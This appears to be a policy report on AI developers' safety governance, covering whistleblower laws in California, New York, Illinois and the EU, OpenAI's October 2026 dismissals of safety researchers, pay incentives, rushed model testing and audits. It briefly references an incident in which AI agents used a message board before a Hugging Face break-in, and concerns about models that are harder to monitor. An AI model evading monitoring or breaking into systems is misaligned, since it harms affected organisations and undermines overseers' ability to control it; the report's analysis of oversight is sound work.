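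Because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, the framework's wording affects what staff can report. If the company promised a test in its framework, an employee can report that the test was skipped without proving any danger. If the company wrote only that it "may" run the test, she has to show a catastrophic risk instead.

#### Did late amendments hollow it out?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. As introduced, the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. Excluding contractors was a real loss because they do much of the testing at some companies and are easier to dismiss than employees.

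Sayidali and colleagues also object to SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. An employee's concern that a model would contribute to 20 deaths in a single incident would fall below it. The same concern would probably meet the older federal standard of a substantial and specific danger. They note that courts have not interpreted that standard as requiring a catastrophe.

The best defence of the final text is that it adds to existing law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. A product engineer who isn't a covered employee is therefore still protected if she reports that her company broke SB 53. The narrow definition matters only for dangers that involve no violation of law, and a legislature might reasonably want specialists to judge those.

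That defence is sound for reports of violations but less convincing for reports of dangers, because the first person to notice a danger may not be a specialist. Some of the people who saw the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in were ordinary security responders. It would be odd if their protection depended on whether their job descriptions mentioned critical safety incidents.

### New York and Illinois

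New York's RAISE Act appears to contain no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, provides much of the missing protection because it covers activities that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and some independent contractors. However, an employee normally must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

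Illinois's SB 315 has whistleblower provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027 and seem to follow California's closely. The state's general Whistleblower Act may prove more useful, because since January 2025 it has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception to states' practice of protecting only reports of violations, but Illinois is now an exception too.

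An engineer with evidence of a danger below SB 53's threshold might therefore have better protection in Chicago or New York than in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group of people: employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to infringements of the Act. The AI Office opened an online channel for reporting suspected infringements anonymously in November 2025, four months after the EU Code's chairs recommended one.

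The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it seems to leave a similar gap to most US law, though a smaller one in practice for the largest models. Article 55 places a broad duty on their developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an engineer who believes her company is ignoring a serious systemic risk can report a suspected breach. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she can also report breaches that haven't happened yet but very likely will.

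People can report straight to an authority without telling the company first. They can also go public and keep their protection in a few situations, such as when the authority takes no appropriate action in time or when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Once someone shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

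These protections depend on where a person is employed. The directive is implemented through national laws, which mostly protect people whose jobs come under that country's employment law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but if the company then fires her under a Californian contract, she may be unable to sue in a European court.

### Federal proposals

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or their own company. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide in time. Remedies would include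 reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to send these disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this version also covers contractors and has the best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress must pass a defence bill every year. They say the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft from 2026, also has whistleblower provisions, which they praise less. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

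| Law or proposal | Who it protects | What they can report | Recipients outside the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the act; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general; federal authorities | Temporary court orders, legal fees; company has to justify its action |
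| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement; public bodies holding hearings | Lawsuit, with civil penalties |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, normally after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay |
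| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Seems to follow SB 53 | Seems to follow SB 53 | Seems to follow SB 53 | Seems to follow SB 53 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Government bodies and courts | Reinstatement, back pay |
| EU directive, through Article 87 | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | Infringements of the AI Act | AI Office and national authorities; the public in limited cases | Employer has to justify its action; remedies vary by country |
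| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees; contractors too in the defence bill version | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of two outside organisations that studied the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation. Wang had helped lead its safety case programme. The dispute is about whether they broke rules on sensitive information or did their jobs in a way the company later decided to punish.

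#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several clear violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

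On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter defending themselves, OpenAI responded that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that, in the same statement, OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns and called critical debate about safety essential. It was also finalising contracts with outside assessors. The company gave no details of the breach but said its work depends on a high level of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

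#### The researchers' account

The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its authors believe that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and each gives a separate explanation:

- **Korbak** writes that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. Close communication with the outside investigators was needed to build trust, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood. He has said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.
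- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. He writes that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
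- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. She has said that OpenAI gave this access as its reason for firing her.

All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site, about a model design that is harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

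They worry most about the effect on former colleagues. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, nobody at OpenAI can tell what is allowed. They ask the company to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

#### What could settle the dispute

The two accounts don't contradict each other on every point. Balesni could have removed everything he thought sensitive and still shared something that a written policy covered, and OpenAI could have found real violations while being keen to find them. Because the company referred to a breach "beyond" the letter, outsiders can't judge its case by checking the researchers' explanations one by one.

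*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) later gave a second-hand report that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. The company reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, the other organisation in the Hugging Face study. The article also reports that the researchers denied sharing any confidential information with outsiders. The disappearing messages made their position look worse because they could suggest that the researchers were hiding something, but many people who work on security use them out of habit. Without the messages, it is also harder for the researchers to prove that the chats were harmless.

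OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner. By Aschenbrenner's account, related in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He said such sharing was normal at the company then, but OpenAI regarded it as a leak. Two such cases in about two and a half years suggest either that the company's safety staff keep ignoring a clear rule or that the rule was never clear enough. Either way, a written policy with examples of permitted and forbidden sharing would have helped the company as much as its staff.

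Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI for the evidence in a letter of 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why the company could fire them for it, and gave it until 13 November to answer. Citing *The New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models in testing, months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Congress can ask better questions when it knows what insiders have told their managers, but it seems to have learned of these warnings from the newspaper's report.

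#### Is a private evaluator a protected recipient?

METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so if the three researchers did share confidential information with people there, none of the laws in the table would clearly protect them.

- **California.** Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects disclosures to private outsiders. The two organisations' staff knew a great deal about the incident, but they were not OpenAI employees with authority to fix it.
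- **New York and Illinois.** Both states' general laws protect reports to public bodies or within the company, so a message to an independent evaluator would not qualify. Illinois's SB 315 had not taken effect.
- **The EU directive.** A private conversation with an evaluator is not a report to an authority, and it doesn't make information public either. An evaluator could qualify if the company had appointed it to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows, but there is no sign that OpenAI had done this.
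- **The federal bill.** It would protect disclosures to government and Congress, and would not have helped here even if it had been law.
- **The EU Code.** The indicator on non-retaliation covers people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the competent authorities. Private contact with an evaluator doesn't clearly fit either description, and the indicator is only an example in any case.

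Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, took a similar view of the law soon after the dismissals. He said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but that the dismissals could still have been wrong (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

The choice of recipient would not necessarily end a lawsuit, though. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and executives. If he was a covered employee and told them about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, that was probably a protected internal report. He would have a case if he could show that OpenAI fired him partly because of that report. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the information breach alone. The researchers have not publicly described their concerns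 in those legal terms, and disagreeing about how closely to monitor models isn't automatically a report of catastrophic danger.

#### Should the law protect it?

There are good reasons to exclude private evaluators. An employee could choose a friend at a small, unelected non-profit with weak computer security and no legal duty to keep secrets. A government office can be slow or short of experts, but it can order the company to act.

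There are also reasons to include them. They often understand the models better than a state attorney general's staff do, and companies already invite them in. Koch and his co-authors point out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The accusation goes further than the public evidence supports, because a company can approve one way of sharing information and reasonably punish another. But the approved way has to be clear, and Korbak says the company was still working it out.

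A law could protect disclosures to evaluators on an official list, as long as the evaluators had agreed to keep the information secure and report serious dangers to a regulator. Companies could act without waiting for such a law. OpenAI's new contracts with outside assessors, for example, could specify which employees may talk to the assessors, what they may discuss and whom to ask when unsure. A promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits would address much of the researchers' complaint without protecting every private conversation.

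### Dissent in the open

Employees can also criticise a company's direction without revealing anything confidential. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them, about a third, worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". No public evidence connects her part in the letter to her dismissal.

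The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had only 13 signatories, and nobody then working at OpenAI signed by name. A company can punish one critic more easily than 394, and a concern shared by so many people is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. The 394 signatories gave an opinion about policy, so they didn't have to prove any violation or danger. California law may also protect them, since it bars employers from controlling employees' political activities, and a petition to the government about AI policy probably counts as one.

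An open letter with a thousand signatures shows the government that many insiders are worried, but it can't replace a disclosure such as a test result, which can show which model to examine. Signing a general letter is also much safer for employees than objecting to a particular launch that their own manager is responsible for, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how freely staff speak at work.

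Testimony can combine the two, because witnesses speak openly and lawmakers can press them for details. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video about an Anthropic whistleblower who stood by testimony warning about AI. Such testimony is most useful when the witness can give a committee dates, documents and names to follow up, since a general warning would add little to the open letters.

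Legal protection for these witnesses is uneven. Section 1102.5 protects California employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only when they testify about violations of law. Under SB 53, a covered employee can warn a "federal authority" about a catastrophic danger, but it isn't settled whether that includes a congressional committee. The federal bill would settle this by naming Congress.

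### The case for confidentiality

Companies have three serious reasons for wanting to control what staff tell outsiders, and the first is security. According to Nolan, *Bloomberg* reported that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. Such details could help someone break into the company's systems, and they may be much easier to steal from an outside researcher's laptop than from OpenAI's servers. If the report is right, it strengthens the company's case considerably, even if the researchers meant no harm.

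The second reason is trade secrets, because staff often move between competitors, evaluators and government. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute. If someone describes a new training method to a friend at a non-profit, that friend could be working for a competitor six months later.

The third is trust, which affects safety as well as profit. Executives who expect leaks will show sensitive results to fewer people, so fewer people will spot problems. The researchers write that the leak behind the article in *The Information* undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs.

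These arguments are strongest against broad publication and weaker against a report to an authority that must keep it secret. Suppose an engineer wants to warn California's attorney general that a model gives more help with weapons than the company has admitted. She can provide the test results and the date executives saw them without revealing the model's weights, its training method or a map of the company's network. A law can require this restraint by protecting only what someone reasonably needs to disclose. The EU directive similarly lifts confidentiality duties only where people have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary.

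US law already protects some disclosures outside the company. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of substantial and specific dangers. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the commission, but leaves those agreements valid for other purposes. SB 53 works in much the same way for covered employees.

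Publication is the hardest case because it can permanently expose a company's secrets. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise, since it requires people to report to an authority first in most cases but lets them go public if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. A company could still object that an employee might misjudge whether a danger is imminent. It could reduce that risk by answering her warning before she concludes that only publication will get a response.

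## Pay, deadlines and resources

Whistleblower laws help employees who have already decided to speak up, but pay, promotion prospects and launch deadlines affect whether they speak up at all. These pressures also influence the executives who have to respond.

### What it costs to ask for a delay

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in equity. A successful launch tends to raise the value of that equity, and staff can sometimes sell soon afterwards. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Promotion can also favour launching, because an engineer can show a shipped product in a performance review much more easily than an accident they helped prevent.

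Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of equity, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. She thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model has a flaw that will cause a serious accident, and that a month's delay would be enough to fix it. The accident would cut the company's value by 20% and do $5 billion of harm to other people. The delay would cut the company's value by 1.5%. She thinks there is a one in four chance that her managers would agree to the delay if she asked. Whatever they decide, asking will hurt her chances of a bonus and a promotion, at an expected cost to her of $20,000.

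| Effect of asking | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Her equity loses value if the launch slips | 25% × 1.5% × $2 million | −$7,500 |
| Her bonus and promotion become less likely | | −$20,000 |
| Her equity may escape the fall after an accident | 25% × 2% × 20% × $2 million | +$2,000 |
| **Total for her** | | **−$25,500** |
| Other people may escape the harm | 25% × 2% × $5 billion | +$25 million |

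She loses $25,500 by asking, and strangers gain about a thousand times as much. Many engineers would ask anyway because they don't want to hurt anyone, but the company is then relying on their consciences to outweigh the financial incentive it created.

Most of her loss comes from the bonus and the promotion. A chief executive with a $500 million stake can order the delay without asking anyone, but it costs the chief executive $7.5 million and avoids an expected loss of $2 million. On these figures, a company should start with its promotion criteria if it wants more warnings, and with its executives' equity if it wants more cautious release decisions.

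The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the answer. For example, if the chance of an accident were above 7.5%, the chief executive would gain financially from the delay. Equity therefore encourages some caution, but only about losses that fall on the company.

### Short tests and scarce computers

A company may book a launch event and promise customers a date while its engineers are still training the model. If training then overruns by two weeks and the date stays fixed, the company has to cut two weeks from the remaining work, which is often testing.

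Testing also needs computing power, and a safety team may have to request it from the executive who also allocates it to training and products. A team that gets too little can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 5% of attempts. Testers with only enough computing power for one attempt will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

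### What the instruments require

Under Measure 8.2 of the EU Code, signatories "will ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for systemic risk, and the resources must be appropriate to the risk. The measure lists staff, money, information and computing power but sets no amounts or percentages.

Measure 8.2 also leaves some doubt about who must do the overseeing. The glossary defines a management body as having both an executive and a supervisory function. Other parts of Commitment 8 specify the supervisory function, which normally means the board, but Measure 8.2 doesn't. A signatory could therefore argue that its executives satisfy the measure by overseeing the budget themselves, even if they also decide how much computing power the next product gets. And because the head of product may be one of the people responsible for risk,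 some of the "resources for managing risk" could go to the product division.

The Code is more precise about tests. Appendix 3.4 (as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and types of test. The teams must also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. Outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate time and resources.

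Signatories must give evaluators enough time, but the Code gives 20 days only as an example. A signatory that allowed five days would not automatically break the Code, but it would need a good explanation. It would probably have to give that explanation in its report to the AI Office, because Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe there the resources their evaluators received. The appendix does not require the 20 days to start after training ends, so a company could spend most of them on an earlier version of the model. The appendix applies only to the full risk assessment, not to the lighter tests that signatories run during development.

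Measure 8.3's indicator on incentives doesn't mention salaries, bonuses, equity or promotion, and no other provision in the Code regulates them. In NIST's Playbook, the entry on safety culture (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1*) suggests policies that "incentivize safety-first mindset" at an organisational and procedural level, but it doesn't specify the form or size of the incentives either.

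Any rule on pay in the AI Act or the state laws would probably have to come from their broader governance duties. In California, a company could bind itself by promising in its published framework that risk staff's bonuses won't depend on launches, because SB 53 would make that promise enforceable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out. The policy says that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". To counter this, it has the company publish safety goals and report whether it met them. It contains no rule on staff pay, but it bars outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The company evidently accepts that a financial stake can bias a judgement about risk, but it applies no such condition to the two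 executives who make the decision. Banning them from owning shares would be impractical, particularly when one is a founder, but the company could limit when they may sell.

### What banks did about bonuses

Before 2008, a trader could earn a large bonus on a deal that looked profitable in December and keep the money when the deal collapsed two years later. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set standards to prevent this. The standards say banks should defer a large part of the variable pay of senior staff and others who take large risks, typically 40% to 60% or more. The deferral should last at least three years, though banks can pay in instalments during that time. A bank should be able to cancel deferred pay that is still unpaid (*malus*) or take back money it has already paid (*clawback*). The standards also call for banks to pay risk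 and compliance staff independently of the business they oversee.

The EU and the UK turned these standards into binding rules. A European banker with a €1 million bonus might receive €400,000 upfront and the rest over four or five years. The US Congress ordered regulators in 2010 to write a rule on bankers' incentive pay, but 15 years later they had not finished it. The UK has since loosened its rules, removing a cap on bonuses in 2023 and shortening the deferral period for the most senior bankers in 2025.

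#### Did the rules change conduct?

The evidence is mixed:

- A study of British banks by Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that the post-crisis pay code changed executives' contracts as regulators intended and that the banks became less risky. More chief executives also left by choice.
- Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found no sign that the EU's cap on bonuses reduced risk. Banks made up for the cap with higher fixed pay.
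- In a laboratory experiment by researchers at the Bank of England and elsewhere, people took less risk when they could lose a bonus or when it was capped. The effect weakened when they had to hit a high target or beat other participants to earn the bonus at all.

The experiment is the most worrying of these for AI, where much of the reward may depend on releasing a better model than a competitor's. But its participants played for small sums and knew that nobody would get hurt.

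Long-term equity alone is a poor substitute for these rules. René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better in the 2008 crisis, and may have done worse. Those executives lost a great deal of money. They seem to have taken the risks because they believed in them, and deferring their pay would not have corrected that belief.

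AI developers also face a problem with retention. In a theoretical paper, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp conclude that deferring pay moderately reliably improves risk management only when managers have good alternatives elsewhere, and that very strict deferral backfires. Leading AI researchers do have good alternatives, which favours moderate rules. But a competitor that wanted to hire one could pay her whatever she would forfeit by leaving, and she would then lose no money by ignoring a risk before she left.

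If an AI company did adopt clawback, cancelling executives' equity after any serious incident would give them a reason to hide incidents, just as safety bonuses can discourage factory workers from reporting injuries. It would be better to cancel equity only when an executive conceals a finding or skips a required review, so that one who reported an honest mistake would keep it.

#### Microsoft's security bonus

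Microsoft is a closer comparison, since it develops AI models itself. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board blamed a company culture that gave security too little priority. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

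The sums were modest. Before the new formula applied, chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received about $5.5 million less as a result, but his total pay rose to $79 million, mostly in shares. The reviews for ordinary staff may matter more because they affect promotion.

No public study has isolated the effect of either change. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations, but much of the vulnerable code was older than the bonus scheme. The scheme covers cybersecurity, so it would not necessarily reward an executive for holding back a dangerous AI model.

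### Rushed tests and missing computers at AI developers

Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI. That may partly reflect how closely journalists cover the company.

After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, since a team can complete every planned test and still have no time to investigate an odd result.

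The same month, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned. In 2023 the company had promised that work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* magazine that it never received the promised share. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking the promise. A quarterly minimum would have let the team complain much earlier.

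In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, including o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. A former employee also criticised testing an intermediate version of a model and then releasing a later one.

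OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is fair, since GPT-4 was new in many ways and a team can rerun an existing set of tests in an afternoon. But automation helps least with the slow work of designing new tests and reading through surprising results. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* treats the report as support for Leike's complaint. The report does offer some support, although the testers were anonymous and the two cases concern different teams.

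In one case at Anthropic, the deadline came from a safety policy. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late because staff were improving their methods, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. It judged the resulting risk to be low and revised the policy to allow six months between rounds, to avoid rushed work. The revision also dropped a figure of 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities, arguing that specific methods go out of date. That argument applies better to test methods than to budgets, because a safety team can cite a fixed share of computing power when another team wants the machines.

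#### What changed in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted delays and large expenses for safety reasons. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems before other research. The following month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), its own researchers had raised.

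It is harder to tell whether safety staff now have more say over resources in ordinary times. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team and told Constantin that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. If so, one senior person can argue for all their budgets. But the *Financial Times* reported that the work is spread across other teams, in which case each specialist may have to negotiate separately.

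Not all staff accounts describe neglect. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's Codex, wrote after leaving in 2025 that the team went from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, but also that the company did more safety work than outsiders might guess, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. There appears to be no published survey of how often safety staff at frontier developers run short of time or computing power. A company could easily collect such figures by recording how many days of testing its safety team asked for and got for each release.

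### When a rival goes first

A company with sensible bonuses and generous test schedules may still hurry because a competitor is about to release something similar. Some company safety frameworks explicitly allow for this pressure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced a clause on relaxing safeguards after a less careful rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

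OpenAI's conditions, such as staying more protective than the other developer, limit the damage but also make the least careful company the reference point. If one developer releases a model with almost no safeguards, every other developer with such a clause can weaken its own safeguards and still be "more protective". OpenAI also has to conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each company can honestly reach that conclusion about its own change while the total risk grows. If six developers each add a separate 2% chance of a disaster, the combined chance is about 11%.

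Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. The company promises to delay in some circumstances when it is ahead or when its competitors are safer. It also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do this. Such a clause lets one company's improvement spread to others, but only if Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing, and it concedes that it often won't.

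The EU Code leaves developers less room to cite a careless competitor as a justification. A signatory can skip some work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". But the reference model must either predate the Code or have been through a full risk assessment, and the signatory must know enough about its design and safeguards. A rival's hastily released model would rarely qualify. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could try to include competitors' behaviour in them, but it would then have to justify to the AI Office how a rival's recklessness made its own model's risk acceptable.

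#### Can a company fix its incentives during a race?

Some people in the industry argue that internal reforms can't achieve much while the race continues. They argue that if a company pays its executives to be patient and loses its customers, investors will replace the executives or the company will shrink. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. Anthropic gave similar reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outside observers regarded this as a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

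OpenAI's behaviour six months later is the best evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI did this with no guarantee that anyone else would follow, but it had just had a very public accident, and its main pause lasted two weeks. A company can evidently tolerate a delay of that length, but nobody has shown that it could tolerate one of six months.

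Internal incentives matter most within the limits set by competition. Competition may determine whether a company has three weeks or three months before a launch, but the company decides whether testers get most of that time or only what is left at the end. It can also stop punishing engineers who ask for another week, which would barely affect its competitive position.

Longer delays probably require rules that apply to every competitor. If all developers had to allow 20 business days for testing, each would lose up to four weeks and their relative positions would barely change. The EU Code comes close to requiring this of its signatories, but it gives the 20-day period only as an example. A developer that ignored such a rule would gain at most four weeks, far less than the six-month lead in Anthropic's hypothetical.

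## How anyone checks that the requirements are met

If a developer told the AI Office that its testers had 20 business days when they had five, computer logs would expose that fairly quickly. Culture is harder to check because no log records when engineers stop objecting to launches. Several methods can help, but a company could pass any one of these checks without changing much.

| Method | What it can reveal about culture | How a company could pass without changing |
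|---|---|---|
| Document review | Who may object, and whether anyone recorded an objection | Write better documents |
| Internal audit | Whether staff follow procedures when nobody outside is looking | Keep sensitive decisions out of the audit plan |
| Certification | Whether a management system exists and operates | Certify a few products and prepare for the visit |
| Outside audit | Whether the company kept its specific promises | Promise little, or agree on a narrow scope |
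| Staff surveys and interviews | Whether people feel able to speak, and what they have seen | Ask easy questions, and ignore who didn't answer |
| Evaluators inside the company | How people behave in an ordinary week | Steer them away from some teams, or redact what they find |
| Regulator requests | Who knew what, and when | Answer exactly what the regulator asked and no more |

### Reading the documents

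Anyone can review published documents without a company's permission. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve company frameworks governance scores from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The median was 20%, and a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 75%. Three leading developers, xAI (16%), Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%), scored below the median, while G42 scored 38%.

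The frameworks had especially weak provisions for checking the company's own work. Most had no provision for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. A few scored higher on outside audit. G42 scored 90% for promising one every year. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, although its reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. All twelve frameworks scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

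A company may do more than its framework mentions, so a reader who checks only the framework can miss some practices. For example, Amazon scored 0% on internal audit, but its cloud division has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for several AI services since 2024. That standard requires internal audits, though the certificate covers only those services and doesn't show that anyone audits Amazon's decisions about frontier models.

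The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index partly avoids this by sending companies a questionnaire. Even so, a company could raise its whistleblowing score (at most 5.7 out of 10 in the 2026 edition) by publishing a policy it already has. This would be useful to staff, but it wouldn't require anyone to change their behaviour.

### Auditors and certificates

Internal auditors can see far more than the public. An auditor could pick five releases at random, find every objection in the messages and test records, and compare its date with the date of the decision to release. If objections regularly arrived after the decision, the review meetings were probably a formality. But internal auditors work for the company, and executives may influence what they examine. The auditors may also lack the technical knowledge to tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

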